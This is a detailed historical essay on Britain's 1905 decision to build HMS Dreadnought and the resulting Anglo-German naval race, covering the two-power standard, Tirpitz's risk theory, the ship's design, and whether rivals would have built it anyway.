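# Britain's Dreadnought decision and the Anglo-German naval race

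## Britain's naval lead and Germany's challenge before 1904

In 1905 Britain, which already had the strongest navy in the world, decided to build HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany began building ships of the same type, and the two countries competed for years to build more of them. An attempt to negotiate a limit failed in 1912. People who study competition between AI developers cite the episode because the leader in a technology chose to escalate, and the usual defence of that choice is that rivals were about to build the new ship anyway. The comparison calls for some caution, because Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, thinks it misleading to describe the naval race as the first or the prototypical arms race among industrial nations.

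### Battleships and the two-power standard

A capital ship is a warship of the largest and most heavily armed class. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, compares capital ships to intercontinental missiles because governments counted them as a measure of national power, much as they later counted nuclear warheads. Until 1906 the most important type was what is now called the pre-dreadnought, a battleship with four heavy guns and many lighter ones. Hurd (1915), in *The German Fleet*, describes a typical British example, the *Majestic* class of the 1890s. These ships displaced about 15,000 tons, made eighteen knots, and carried four 12-inch guns, twelve 6-inch guns and many smaller ones. Designers expected much from the lighter guns, which fired faster. German naval advisers around 1900 relied on them so heavily that they gave each of their battleships eighteen.

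Britain needed these ships more than its rivals did. By 1900 imports supplied more than half the calories its population ate, and its factories ran on imported materials. An enemy could do serious harm without sinking every merchant ship, as Lord George Hamilton, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the navy), explained in a speech on 7 March 1889, recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He doubted that ten or even twenty enemy cruisers could cut off the food supply, but he worried that merchants would lose confidence in the fleet at the outbreak of war. Trade depended on safe and affordable freight, so whole branches of commerce might then stop before the enemy had done much.

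In the same speech Hamilton set out the two-power standard. From earlier ministers' speeches, he concluded that their leading idea had been a fleet at least equal to those of any two other countries. The government asked for up to £21.5 million for new ships, which Hansard shows spread over as many as seven financial years, and the request led to the Naval Defence Act of 1889. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* records Hamilton telling the Commons that by 1894 the Act would make the British navy equal in fighting power to any two foreign navies combined.

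Ernest Pretyman, the Admiralty's spokesman in the Commons, confirmed in Hansard (1904) that the standard covered only battleships. Cruiser numbers were calculated separately, based on how much trade the ships had to protect. The Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, later accepted a stricter version of the standard in Hansard (1908), a margin of ten per cent over the next two powers in capital ships.

A standard of this kind has no fixed ceiling, because every ship a major rival builds raises the British requirement. In principle, the requirement could also fall if rivals stopped building, and in the 1880s this nearly happened. Hamilton said he had once hoped to lay down no more battleships after the *Nile* and the *Trafalgar*. France had practically stopped building them, since many officers believed that cheap torpedo boats had made them too vulnerable, and other countries had followed the French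 example. Then quick-firing guns and new explosives revived interest in the battleship, construction resumed abroad, and Hamilton told the House that Britain had a duty to make similar efforts. The pause had depended on a technical judgement that the naval powers happened to share, and there was no agreement to preserve it when that judgement changed.

France and Russia increased their own naval spending as Britain did, according to EBSCO's reference article on the Act. This is a simple example of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, so both arm. Even if Britain added ten battleships only to guard its food imports, a French admiral would still have to plan for ten more battleships that could blockade his ports. Any battleships France ordered in response would then raise the number Britain needed to meet the two-power standard.

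### Counting the fleets in 1904

The table compares the navies about a year before the *Dreadnought* decision. The first column comes from an official return to Parliament, updated to the end of 1903 and reprinted for American readers in Hopkins and Bond's *Relative Strength In Materiel Principal Navies*. The second comes from Hansard (1904), where the question put to the Admiralty did not cover France or Japan.

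| Country | First-class battleships built, 1 January 1904 | Battleships under construction, April 1904 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 49 | 8 |
| France | 20 | not given |
| Germany | 14 | 8 |
| Russia | 12 | 9 |
| United States | 12 | 13 |
| Japan | 6 | not given |

The return counted battleships as "first-class" according to each country's own classification, and a ship kept its class for as long as it stayed on the fighting list. In Hansard's *Classification of Battleships*, the MP Sir Charles Dilke objected that this overstated the strength of the older navies. The British total, for example, included the *Collingwood*, a ship of 9,500 tons launched in 1882. Pretyman replied that informed readers would allow for this, since Germany, Japan and the United States had no large battleships from before 1893. The fourteen German ships were therefore newer on average than the 49 British ones, but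 they were weaker ship for ship. Hurd describes two German classes, ten ships in all, whose main guns had a bore of only 9.4 inches when practically every other navy was mounting 12-inch guns.

Whether Britain still met its own standard depended on which ships were counted. It had 49 first-class ships against 34 for France and Germany together. The Spectator (1904) reported Pretyman's battleship figures in March 1904 as 63 for Britain, 64 for France and Russia together, and 61 for France and Germany together. Two months later, in Hansard (1904), he gave totals that included ships still under construction. Britain's total had fallen from 70 in 1900 to 65 in 1904, while the combined total for France and Germany had risen from 57 to 74.

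Most of the apparent decline came from the removal of old ships. Britain had 70 battleships in 1900, including 23 of the second or third class, and 65 in 1904, including only six of those classes. Hopkins and Bond's lists put 26 French and German ships in the lower classes. Without all these older ships, Britain had 59 first-class battleships built or under construction, against about 48 for France and Germany combined. This lead was much smaller than a comparison with Germany alone suggests.

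Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, and in May 1905 the Japanese destroyed the fleet that Russia had sent to the Far East. The Fortnightly Review's *The Battle of the Sea of Japan* (1905) describes a great armada reduced within days to a handful of ships. The Russian row of the table was now out of date, and Russia's navy was no longer one of the two against which Britain had to measure its own. Britain's lead in existing battleships therefore widened in the same year that it chose to make them obsolete. A new type of ship would restart the count close to zero, and Britain, with 49 old battleships, had much more to lose from this than Germany, with 14.

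### The Navy Laws and the risk theory

In 1898 Germany was hardly in this competition. Hurd counts four modern German battleships, which he regards as effectively coast-defence vessels because they carried 680 tons of coal, while a *Majestic* could carry 1,850. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had become head of the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, set out to change this by law. His first Navy Law, of 1898, fixed the fleet at nineteen battleships, including existing ships, to be reached in six years, and set the age at which each ship would be replaced automatically.

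The legal form mattered as much as the number. Once the Reichstag, the German parliament, had passed the law, it could not refuse the yearly money without breaking it, and any reduction meant amending the law. In Britain, Sondhaus notes, Parliament voted money for battleships one year at a time after the programme of 1889 ended. A British government could therefore cut or enlarge its programme every spring.

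Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured a Reichstag committee that nobody intended to propose a new plan, but the government announced one before the end of the year. Britain was then at war with the Boers in South Africa. German opinion strongly favoured the Boers, and the British seizure of a German mail steamer, the *Bundesrat*, turned public irritation with Britain into fury. The second Navy Law passed in June 1900. It doubled the battle fleet to 38 battleships, each to be replaced after twenty-five years: two flagships, four squadrons of eight, and four in reserve. Sondhaus gives a building rate of three ships a year and a completion date of 1920. He argues that Tirpitz deliberately asked for his fleet in stages, because requesting it all at once would have offended the Reichstag and caused a crisis with Britain. Three amendments, or *Novellen*, enlarged the programme further between 1906 and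 1912.

Tirpitz did not expect to equal the British navy. He thought that he did not need to, for reasons that his staff set out in the Imperial Naval Office's draft memorandum *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900) and, more guardedly, in the memorandum published with the law, which Hurd translates. Put together, the argument of the risk theory runs like this:

1. Germany cannot defeat Britain by attacking its merchant shipping. Cruisers need fortified bases overseas, and the British lead in bases and ships is too large to close.
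2. Britain has a second weak point. It lacks an army strong enough to protect the country if the home fleet is beaten. A German battle fleet that can take on the home fleet threatens something Britain cannot afford to lose.
3. The German fleet can be the smaller one. Britain will not usually be able to concentrate all its ships in the North Sea. Even if it does, and wins, its losses will leave it too weak to face the other naval powers.
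4. Two-thirds of British strength is enough. The Naval Office put the German battle fleet at one-third of the British under the law of 1898 and at two-thirds under the new one. Many strategists of the time, Sondhaus writes, gave a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent an even chance in battle.
5. Britain cannot simply build faster. Its fleet is so large that replacing old ships will absorb much of its effort, and it struggles to find crews. Germany will also train its crews harder and keep a larger share of its ships in service.
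6. A Britain that cannot fight Germany at an acceptable price will make concessions. 1914-1918-online describes the fleet as a lever for coercing Britain into accepting Germany as an equal among global empires.

The plan left Germany exposed until its fleet reached the two-to-three ratio. Before then, the fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it, and the British might attack while they could still win easily, much as they had in 1807 when they seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen. German planners called this period the danger zone, and on the timetable of 1900 it could last most of two decades. Tirpitz's approach was to stay vague about his final aims and, as Sondhaus reports, to refuse negotiations until the programme was complete.

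The claim about building rates was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Pretyman reported in Hansard (1905) that Britain laid down thirteen battleships from 1900 to 1904 and Germany ten. If both countries had kept to that pace while their older ships wore out, the German fleet would eventually have passed the two-thirds mark. But Britain was also building far more of everything else. Hansard's figures for new ships in the five years to March 1905, excluding torpedo boats and submarines, come to about 602,000 tons and £46.7 million for Britain, against 199,000 tons and £18.8 million for Germany. Step 5 in effect assumed that Britain would not move money from cruisers to battleships, but a government already spending two and a half times as much could do so if it became frightened enough.

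Step 3 was also weakening. In May 1904 Pretyman could name only five British battleships in commission outside European waters, so the fleet was not widely scattered, although many of the rest were in the Mediterranean, days away from the North Sea. The third parties who were supposed to exploit a costly British victory were also becoming less threatening. Britain had been allied with Japan since 1902, and in April 1904 it settled its main colonial disputes with France.

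The Naval Office headed its draft "Securing Germany against an English Attack", and the German naval laws partly fit the pattern of a security dilemma, because Germans built ships out of fear of the British navy and those ships frightened the British. Tirpitz's plan to use the fleet to put pressure on Britain fits the pattern less well, since it depended on making the British feel somewhat insecure. Reassurance alone could not have removed the conflict unless Germany also gave up some of Tirpitz's aims for the fleet.

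### What Britain had noticed by 1904

Very little of this was secret. The memorandum of 1900 was a public document. Hurd quotes a retired German admiral, von der Goltz, who wrote at about the same time that a war with England was not at all improbable and that Germany's chances were improving daily. In 1902 Lord Selborne, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Cabinet that Germany was building its navy with a war against Britain in mind.

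The Spectator (1902) surveyed German writing in favour of the fleet and found that the most frequent term was "blockade", which it took to be what Germans feared most. The following spring, The Spectator (1903) printed a reading list that included *Die Abrechnung mit England* ("The Reckoning with England"), which had gone through four editions in its first year. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1904-5*, one speaker described the rise of two new naval powers, Germany and the United States, as the serious development of the period.

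Sondhaus dates the British sense of threat later, to 1906. That may well be right for the general public, but it is hard to reconcile with Selborne's warning or with the Admiralty's calculations in March 1904, which tested the fleet against France and Germany as well as the traditional pair of France and Russia. The Admiralty had good reason to include Germany. According to the official figures, Germany had laid down 27 battleships since 1889, the year of the Naval Defence Act, compared with 26 for Russia and 22 for France.

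## How HMS Dreadnought was designed and built, 1904–1906

The Admiralty fixed the main features of HMS *Dreadnought* in the winter of 1904–05, the government included the ship in the spending plans of March 1905, and workers at Portsmouth laid the keel on 2 October. The ship was launched in February 1906, and many accounts wrongly date Britain's decision to that year. The dates matter for judging what the Admiralty could have known when it decided, because foreign building plans and the Russo-Japanese War both moved quickly in 1905.

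### The decision of 1905

Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, on 20 October 1904. According to the naval blog Naval Gazing, he got the post because he promised to control spending without weakening the fleet. Lord Selborne, the minister above him, wanted to save money. The naval-history site Navy General Board puts Selborne's programme for the next two financial years at five battleships and eight armoured cruisers, which were large, fast ships with lighter guns and thinner armour than battleships. Selborne treated those numbers as maximums and hoped to reduce them.

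Fisher already knew roughly what he wanted. According to Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, he circulated a paper in May 1904, while still commanding at Portsmouth, proposing that the navy build only four main types of vessel, including a 21-knot battleship and a 25-knot armoured cruiser. The battleship's main guns would all be the same size, which would save money. Soon after taking office, Fisher asked Philip Watts, the director of naval construction, to design such a ship. Norman Friedman's history of British battleships, quoted in *The Development of HMS Dreadnought*, dates the first answer from Watts's deputy, J. H. Narbeth, to 22 November 1904. Fisher then persuaded the Board of Admiralty to specify 12-inch guns and a speed of at least 21 knots.

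The Committee on Designs met from January 1905 to work out the rest of the design. *The Design and Construction of the Battleship Dreadnought* (Brown, 1980) names Fisher, Prince Louis of Battenberg, John Jellicoe, Reginald Bacon and Watts among the members. Fisher picked the members and took the chair, and the committee could not reopen what the Admiralty had already decided, so it was no real check on whether Britain should build the ship. It did give Fisher an apparently independent body to cite to critics. Its useful work was on engineering questions, such as where to put the turrets, which engines to use and how to protect the magazines.

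Arthur Balfour's Conservative government was politically responsible for the ship. Selborne was First Lord when the navy estimates for 1905–06 appeared at the beginning of March. Ross lists their main items as one battleship and four armoured cruisers, one of which the government later dropped. Selborne left the Admiralty that month, and his successor, Lord Cawdor, was in charge when the navy ordered the guns and laid the keel. The Liberals took office in December 1905, when the ship was already under construction.

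Members of Parliament had little idea what kind of battleship they were paying for. On 10 April 1905 Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the Liberal leader, asked about the committee. Pretyman replied that it had reported and that the Admiralty was acting on its report (Hansard, 1905). The Admiralty would publish neither the report nor the committee's terms of reference. Ross notes that a year later, when the *Dreadnought* was already afloat, the naval correspondent of *The Times*, who usually supported Fisher, asked for a full public discussion of the design before the navy spent any more money.

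### Why the guns were all one size

A naval gun of this period was unlikely to hit a distant ship with its first shot, because nobody could measure the distance well enough. Brown's *The Russo-Japanese War* mentions a Russian trial off Madagascar in which rangefinders gave anything from 7,300 to 11,000 metres for a target. Gunners therefore fired several shells together in a salvo, saw whether the splashes rose in front of the target or behind it, raised or lowered the guns, and fired again. When some splashes fell short and others beyond, they had the range.

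Guns of different sizes made it much harder to find the range by watching shell splashes. A 12-inch gun and a 9.2-inch gun need different elevations to reach the same distance, so a correction based on the wrong splash would make the next salvo worse. Brown thinks observers could never have told apart the splashes of two calibres close in size. A captain could order the smaller guns to stop firing while the big ones found the range, but much of his ship's armament would then be idle.

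The higher rate of fire that had justified the smaller guns was also becoming less of an advantage. By the early 1900s gunnery experts expected battles at around 6,000 yards, where any gun crew had to wait for its shells to land before correcting its aim. Naval Gazing estimates that the better heavy guns could by then fire about one and a half rounds a minute, as fast as this wait allowed. The increasing range of torpedoes gave captains another reason to keep their distance.

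The *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns in five twin turrets. Three turrets stood on the centreline and one on each side, so eight guns could fire to either side, twice as many as on an older battleship. Each salvo also gave observers more splashes to judge by. The only other guns were 27 small ones for driving off torpedo boats.

The designers mistakenly put the foremast directly behind a funnel, so hot exhaust gases blew over the platform from which officers were supposed to watch the shell splashes. The navy never fixed the problem.

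### Turbines and speed

Earlier battleships had piston engines, in which steam pushed heavy metal parts up and down many times a minute. These engines could not run at full power for long without risking a breakdown, and according to 1914-1918-online they needed lengthy overhauls in port. Brown reports that the Japanese navy held its ships to about 15 knots even in battle to spare the machinery. The cruiser *Iwate* ran its engines at their full rate for less than two hours in the entire war.

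In a turbine, steam turns a bladed shaft directly, without heavy parts moving back and forth. Destroyers and small passenger ships had already used turbines successfully, but no battleship had. The committee chose turbines on 18 January 1905, after calculating that they would save 1,100 tons. Politicians effectively capped the price of a battleship, as Brown points out, so extra speed normally meant giving up guns or armour. Turbines let the designers avoid most of that sacrifice.

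The ship reached 21.6 knots on trials in October 1906. Its speed over long distances was probably more impressive. Early in 1907 it crossed the Atlantic from Trinidad to Portsmouth at an average of 19 knots, faster than the typical top speed of an older battleship (15 to 18 knots).

Naval officers disagreed about how much a few extra knots were worth in battle. Brown describes war games that led Captain H. J. May to conclude in 1902 that speed mattered little, because a slower fleet could turn inside a faster one and keep its guns pointing at the enemy. In 1906 May's successor, Captain Slade, answered that this worked only in open water and only if the slower fleet had nowhere it needed to go. A faster fleet could also decide whether to fight at all. The American naval writer Alfred Mahan made the more practical objection that a fast new ship would have to sail with slow old ones. This was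 especially true for Britain, which had far more slow battleships than any other country. The *Dreadnought* could use its full speed with the fleet only after Britain had built several more ships like it.

### Comparison with the *Lord Nelson* class

The two *Lord Nelson*-class battleships, the last British pre-dreadnoughts, were under construction at the same time as *Dreadnought*. Their designers had already replaced the usual 6-inch guns with 9.2-inch ones, which were effective at longer ranges.

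| | *Lord Nelson* class | HMS *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy guns | four 12-inch, ten 9.2-inch | ten 12-inch |
| 12-inch guns firing to one side | four | eight |
| Engines | piston | turbine |
| Designed speed | 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Displacement, fully loaded | about 17,800 tons | 20,730 tons |
| Cost | about £1.5 million | £1.67 million to £1.79 million |

Counting only 12-inch guns slightly overstates the *Dreadnought*'s advantage over a *Lord Nelson*, which could also fire five 9.2-inch guns to one side. Those guns closed much of the gap in weight of shell. The *Dreadnought*'s main advantage was that its observers could correct the fire of all its main guns together.

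Sources put the *Dreadnought*'s cost at £1,672,483, £1,783,883 or £1,785,683. The Admiralty's figure at the time was about £1.68 million, which Sir William White, a former director of naval construction, thought far too low. According to Ross, White argued that the navy could have met its building schedule only by ordering complicated parts in earlier years, so that their cost appeared in other accounts. White was one of Fisher's opponents, but the disagreement among later sources suggests that the accounts were not straightforward.

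On the published figures, the *Dreadnought* cost between 11 and 19 per cent more than a *Lord Nelson*. This was a small premium for a ship that was three knots faster and could fire twice as many 12-inch guns to either side. According to Navy General Board, Fisher regarded value for money as the ship's main advantage. But a rival navy that could afford a new battleship of the old type could probably afford one of the new type too.

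### Building the ship in fourteen months

A large warship normally took about two years to build, but Fisher wanted the *Dreadnought* finished in one. He chose the navy's own dockyard at Portsmouth, which he had once run and which had a reputation as the fastest in the world. Ross argues that Fisher could push the work along there in ways he could not in a private yard, where shareholders might object to the disruption.

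Much of the speed came from preparation. The dockyard began stockpiling material and making parts in May 1905, and had put in about 6,000 man-weeks of work before the official start. The designers simplified the internal structure and used a few types of standard plate that differed only in thickness, so workers spent less time cutting and fitting individual pieces. The workforce grew from 1,100 to 3,000. Men who had worked 48 hours a week on earlier ships now worked 69, with compulsory overtime and half an hour for lunch.

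According to some accounts, including 1914-1918-online, the dockyard also used guns and turrets already completed for other ships. This is doubtful because the Admiralty didn't order the *Dreadnought*'s guns and turrets until July 1905. More likely, the manufacturers gave them priority over those for the *Lord Nelson* class. Either way, part of the time saved on the *Dreadnought* came from putting it ahead of other ships.

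King Edward VII launched the hull on 10 February 1906, a little over four months after the keel was laid. Sea trials began on 3 October, and the ship joined the fleet in December. Fisher claimed she was built in 366 days, but the naval historian Wright explains that Fisher stopped counting at the first trials in the dockyard basin. Wright puts the true time at about fourteen months, which he still considers extraordinary. Counting from May 1905, when preliminary work began, gives about nineteen months.

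Fisher hoped this pace would discourage competitors and, in Ross's interpretation, stun them into hesitating over their own programmes. If Britain could produce such ships in about a year, a country that needed three would never catch up, however early it started. But this would deter rivals only if they believed Britain could repeat the performance, and there were good reasons to doubt it. White said at the time that the navy could not, and the next large ships took much longer. The Admiralty also treated the *Dreadnought* as an experiment and put off ordering more battleships until it had tried the first one. This was sensible engineering practice, but it used up part of the time the dockyard had gained.

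The Admiralty combined this display with a good deal of secrecy. The dockyard screened the slipway, and officials tried to make the ship seem like an ordinary battleship. White thought the secrecy useless because it kept information from the British public but not from foreign professionals, who could find out what they needed about so large a ship. It may have hidden some details for a few months, but anyone looking at the finished ship could count its turrets, so the main idea could not have stayed hidden for long.

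### The Tsushima claim

Contrary to a common story, the Japanese victory at Tsushima cannot have inspired the *Dreadnought*'s design, because the battle began only on 27 May 1905. By then Fisher's committee had reported, the estimates had been public for almost three months, and Pretyman had told the Commons that the Admiralty was acting on the report. The Admiralty could still have changed its mind after the battle, since the guns were not yet on order and the keel would not be laid for another four months, but at most Tsushima confirmed a choice already made.

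The Battle of the Yellow Sea has a better claim than Tsushima to have influenced the design. On 10 August 1904 the Russian and Japanese fleets opened fire there at more than 12,000 yards, twice the range that experts had expected. Brown found that the committee's minutes briefly mention the battle as confirming the members' views on speed and big guns. Captain William Pakenham, the chief British observer with the Japanese fleet, reported that when 12-inch guns were firing, shots from 10-inch guns went unnoticed. His examples were the guns of two Russian ships, the *Peresvet* and the *Pobeda*. Both were lost at Port Arthur in December 1904, so he cannot have been describing Tsushima. He was also writing only about the effect on morale, which Brown says later writers too often fail to mention.

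The idea of a battleship with uniform guns predates even the Battle of the Yellow Sea. Fisher's paper proposing such a ship dates from May 1904. Navy General Board traces British sketches by Watts and Narbeth to November 1902 and August 1903, and designers abroad were working on similar plans before Tsushima.

The story probably survives because Fisher and his supporters cited the war so freely afterwards. Brown observes that Fisher tended to use it as evidence for whatever he currently favoured. He presented the scrapping of old ships as a lesson of the war, although he had proposed it in detail before the fighting started. The evidence from Tsushima was more mixed than his side admitted. The Russian battleship *Orel*, which surrendered, took only about five hits from 12-inch shells and 39 from 6-inch ones. The few heavy shells made up a large share of the total weight that hit her, which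 supported the case for big guns. But splinters from smaller shells had stopped Russian crews from putting out fires and plugging holes, which supported the other side, including White.

The war did change one part of the *Dreadnought*. In February 1904 a Japanese torpedo hit the Russian battleship *Tsesarevich*, which stayed afloat. British designers credited a thick steel wall inside the hull. They added similar protection around the *Dreadnought*'s magazines when the design was almost complete, and made the waterline armour an inch thinner to save weight. Brown notes that the torpedo probably struck behind the protected section, so the wall had not saved the Russian ship.

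### The *Invincible* class

The *Dreadnought* was one of four large ships Britain built under the 1905–06 programme. The other three, the *Invincible*, *Inflexible* and *Indomitable*, appeared in the estimates as armoured cruisers. They were the first battlecruisers, although the navy adopted that name only in 1911. Each carried eight 12-inch guns and could make about 25 knots, four more than the *Dreadnought*. Fisher wanted them to be fast enough to catch weaker ships and escape stronger ones. They would also scout for the battle fleet and, if necessary, join it in action.

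The designers gained the extra speed mainly by giving up armour. Fisher had first asked for 9.2-inch or 10-inch guns and an armour belt 6 inches thick, rising to 8 inches in places. The committee preferred 12-inch guns, and Navy General Board reports that he agreed to them only reluctantly. The final design had less armour than he had originally specified. Jellicoe calculated that a ship needed at least 11 inches of armour to resist 12-inch shells at 6,000 yards. The new cruisers could therefore seriously damage a battleship but could not safely withstand the same fire.

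They also took much longer to build. Private yards built all three, and labour disputes delayed the *Invincible* by at least three months. According to Ross, the first was ready for evaluation only in the autumn of 1908 and the last was finished in March 1909. Ross believes that Fisher cared more about these ships than about the *Dreadnought*, which he had meant as a step towards them. If so, finishing the battleship first worked against him, because for two years it was the only example of his ideas that anyone could see.

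Near the end of 1905 Fisher set up another committee to consider merging the two types. A sketch dated 2 December combined ten 12-inch guns and armour similar to the *Dreadnought*'s with a speed of 24 knots. The committee turned it down and recommended more ships of the *Dreadnought* type instead. The ship would have been about 25 per cent larger, and three would have cost as much as four *Dreadnoughts*. It also needed three-gun turrets, which Britain did not have and would have needed years to develop. *Navy General Board* quotes a further reason. The committee did not want to make the *Dreadnought*, which was still on the slipway, obsolete "until we possess sufficient superiority in modern Armoured Vessels over other countries".

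## Would rivals have built it anyway? The case for and against going first

The usual defence of HMS *Dreadnought*, the inevitability argument, is that somebody was about to build such a ship whatever Britain did, so Britain did better to build the first one itself. Ross traces the standard version to Arthur Marder, the American historian whose work later writers either built on or attacked. In it, Britain built the ship because other powers, most notably Germany, were planning similar ones.

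Fisher told a journalist in 1911 that his one great rule was to "never explain", so readers have to assemble his reasoning from his policy papers and from what his defenders wrote later. It has three steps:

1. The new type was coming. Better guns and longer ranges were pushing designers in several navies towards a battleship with uniform heavy guns. Brown, whom Ross quotes, called the *Dreadnought* "a ship whose time had come".
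2. A rival would build one soon. Fisher collected signs of foreign interest. According to Navy General Board, he reprinted for his colleagues a French parliamentary report by Charles Bos, which called existing battleship speeds "absolutely insufficient".
3. Following a rival would cost Britain more than leading. British yards built faster and more cheaply than any others, so an early start would give Britain several of the new ships before anyone else had one. A late start might leave a period in which a foreign ship could outfight anything Britain had.

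The argument for going first also depends heavily on the assumption that rivals would have built the ship even if Britain had not. If a rival would build it only because Britain had done so, the rival's ship is a drawback of going first and can't be a reason for it.

### The designs that already existed

The idea of uniform guns was old by 1905. Mendl, in *The Birth of the Dreadnought*, credits Fisher with starting the ship but calls it the result of "a long and slow development". He traces that development back to 1845, when a commission of American naval captains proposed limiting the whole fleet to two sizes of gun. We can infer little about timing from this, since sixty more years passed before anyone built an all-big-gun battleship.

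Two proposals published in 1903 are better evidence. *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a popular naval annual, carried "An Ideal Battleship for the British Fleet" by the Italian naval architect Vittorio Cuniberti. He proposed a ship with twelve 12-inch guns, fast enough to overtake any enemy and force a fight. Lieutenant Homer Poundstone of the US Navy proposed a battleship with twelve 11-inch guns.

Ross finds it inconceivable that Fisher missed either article, while 1914-1918-online says only that Cuniberti may have influenced the design. Either way, neither article shows that a rival was about to build such a ship. Both were published proposals, and Cuniberti addressed his to the British. *Jane's* made the idea public, but the Admiralty could not learn from it which governments would pay for such a ship.

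Japan was the first country to begin an all-big-gun battleship, the *Satsuma*, but did not complete it as one. It authorised the ship in 1904 and laid the keel in May 1905, five months before the *Dreadnought*'s. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, the designers planned twelve 12-inch guns, but Japan was short of 12-inch barrels and gave the ship four of them and twelve 10-inch guns. Observers on the *Satsuma* therefore still had to tell the splashes of two similar calibres apart.

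The United States came next. In March 1905, the same month the British government presented its own estimates, Congress authorised two battleships, *South Carolina* and *Michigan*, with eight 12-inch guns each. The Americans raised some turrets to fire over others, so all eight guns could fire to either side. The *Dreadnought* needed ten guns to fire eight to either side, because the British did not believe this arrangement would work. But the Americans were in no hurry, and did not lay the *South Carolina*'s keel until December 1906, when the *Dreadnought* was joining the fleet.

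Three navies had chosen designs of the Dreadnought type by the spring of 1905, before any of them could have seen another's ship. This strongly supports the claim that such ships would have been built even if Britain had not gone first.

The foreign ships were less radical than the *Dreadnought*, however. Both the *Satsuma* and the *South Carolina* had piston engines. The National Interest describes the *South Carolina* as, in effect, an existing American hull with its guns rearranged, which could lead a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts without difficulty. If Britain had waited, the first all-big-gun battleships would probably have been fairly slow ships that fitted into existing fleets, and they would have arrived in about 1910, when Japan and the United States finished theirs. Britain added turbines, which neither country had planned to use and which did much to make older battleships look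 outdated so suddenly.

### Whether a threatening rival would have built one

Japan was Britain's ally, and the Admiralty had left the United States out of its main fleet comparisons in 1904. So Britain was not preparing to fight either of the two countries committed to the new type.

Herwig, in *New Course*, writes that a Japanese decision to start two 20,000-ton ships naturally affected Fisher's decision. It may have made him more impatient. But he had proposed a battleship with uniform guns in May 1904, and an ally's new ship was a weak reason for Britain to devalue its own fleet. Foreign ships could have mattered indirectly, because Germany could have copied the type once Japan or the United States had shown that it worked, but Britain would then have had several years' warning.

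The argument for haste therefore depends mostly on what Germany was planning before it learned of the British design, and historians disagree about this. In a 2007 article on whether the *Dreadnought* was a blunder or a stroke of genius, John Brooks maintains that the German navy would not consider more than four 11-inch guns until it heard of the ship. In his view, Fisher was working from poor intelligence. Navy General Board, relying on research by Dirk Nottelmann, reports that Tirpitz's Imperial Naval Office had been looking at all-big-gun ships since 1904.

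Nottelmann could be right about what German designers drew and Brooks about what their superiors were willing to adopt, since a naval staff can sketch many ships that it never intends to build. On either account, Germany had no all-big-gun battleship on order when it learned of the British one.

Nottelmann also argues that the British *Lord Nelson* class, with its heavier secondary guns, provoked the first German all-big-gun designs. If so, German designers were already reacting to British ships, which makes it harder to argue that Germany would have built all-big-gun ships whatever Britain did. But it also raises a problem for Brooks, who thinks Britain should have taken another gradual step with its pre-dreadnoughts, because an improved *Lord Nelson* might have pushed the Germans in the same direction, only more slowly.

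It is also unclear how much of this Fisher knew. Navy General Board says only that he may have been aware of the German work. If he wasn't, it can't have been his reason for building the ship, though it would make his guess look better in hindsight.

Britain's own shipyards helped spread new types of warship to other countries. In January 1904 Fisher wrote to the Prime Minister, Arthur Balfour, about the fast cruiser he wanted. Ross quotes his hope that the private firm Armstrong would build one on speculation, so that "all the world will bid for it". By 1910, according to The National Interest, Brazil owned battleships more powerful than the *Dreadnought*, obtained through British contracts. Some of the spread that Fisher's defenders treat as inevitable therefore came through a trade he had been happy to encourage.

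### What it had cost to follow France

Before Fisher, the Admiralty's long-standing policy was to let other navies risk building a new type of warship first, and then outbuild them. The best-known example is the race to build ironclads (warships protected by iron armour), which began in 1858.

In March 1858, France ordered the *Gloire* and two similar ships. Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, explains that the British had an ironclad design ready by then. They chose not to build it because they did not want to start an arms race and expected to outbuild France if they had to. They ordered their first seagoing ironclad, HMS *Warrior*, in May 1859.

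Waiting fourteen months allowed Britain to reply with a better ship. The French *Gloire* had a wooden hull covered with iron plates, which was cheap and easy to build, but the wood rotted behind the plates and had trouble supporting their weight. Britain's *Warrior* had a hull made entirely of iron. France ordered two larger ships in response, and in 1860 it adopted a plan for forty ironclads and twenty floating batteries, which were armoured gun platforms for use near the coast. It ordered ten of the ironclads and nine of the batteries, the most that French resources could handle. In December 1861 Napoleon III gave up his power to raise extra money without consulting the legislature, and Andrew Lambert treats this as the effective end of the race. France finished the ironclads of 1860 only between 1865 and 1867.

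Following a rival was still expensive and at times alarming. In early 1861 the naval members of the Board of Admiralty warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862 (Fuller, *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*). The *Warrior* had no armour at its ends, and the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". The Admiralty had expected to pay £31.50 a ton for the ship and paid about £42. Work on an improved version, the *Achilles*, began in August 1861 and took more than three years. In the Commons, one member complained that Britain had gone on building obsolete ships long after other countries had changed, and that the *Warrior* had been launched seven months late (Hansard, 1861).

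In 1861 the Admiralty began converting unfinished wooden battleships into ironclads, which saved time and money. Only a country that was already building many wooden battleships could have done this.

Historians differ on how frightened the government was. Andrew Lambert argues that Palmerston never considered the French ships a serious threat, since Britain was always going to answer them, and that he used the public alarm to justify high taxes and new dockyard defences. Fuller believes that the Admiralty's own alarm was genuine. Both may be right, since Lambert is describing Palmerston and Fuller is describing the Admiralty. Either way, Britain had two or three uncomfortable years but kept its naval supremacy.

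In some respects, waiting should have been easier in 1905 than in 1858. France, which built first in 1858, was Britain's main rival, while the country that built first in 1905 was an ally. Britain also had an unusually large lead in existing battleships after Russia's defeat at Tsushima. But Germany was a stronger industrial competitor than France had been, and heavy turrets were now a bottleneck. Navy General Board notes that the twin 12-inch mounting that entered service in 1907 had taken several years to develop. A navy that waited without preparing could have fallen behind by that long.

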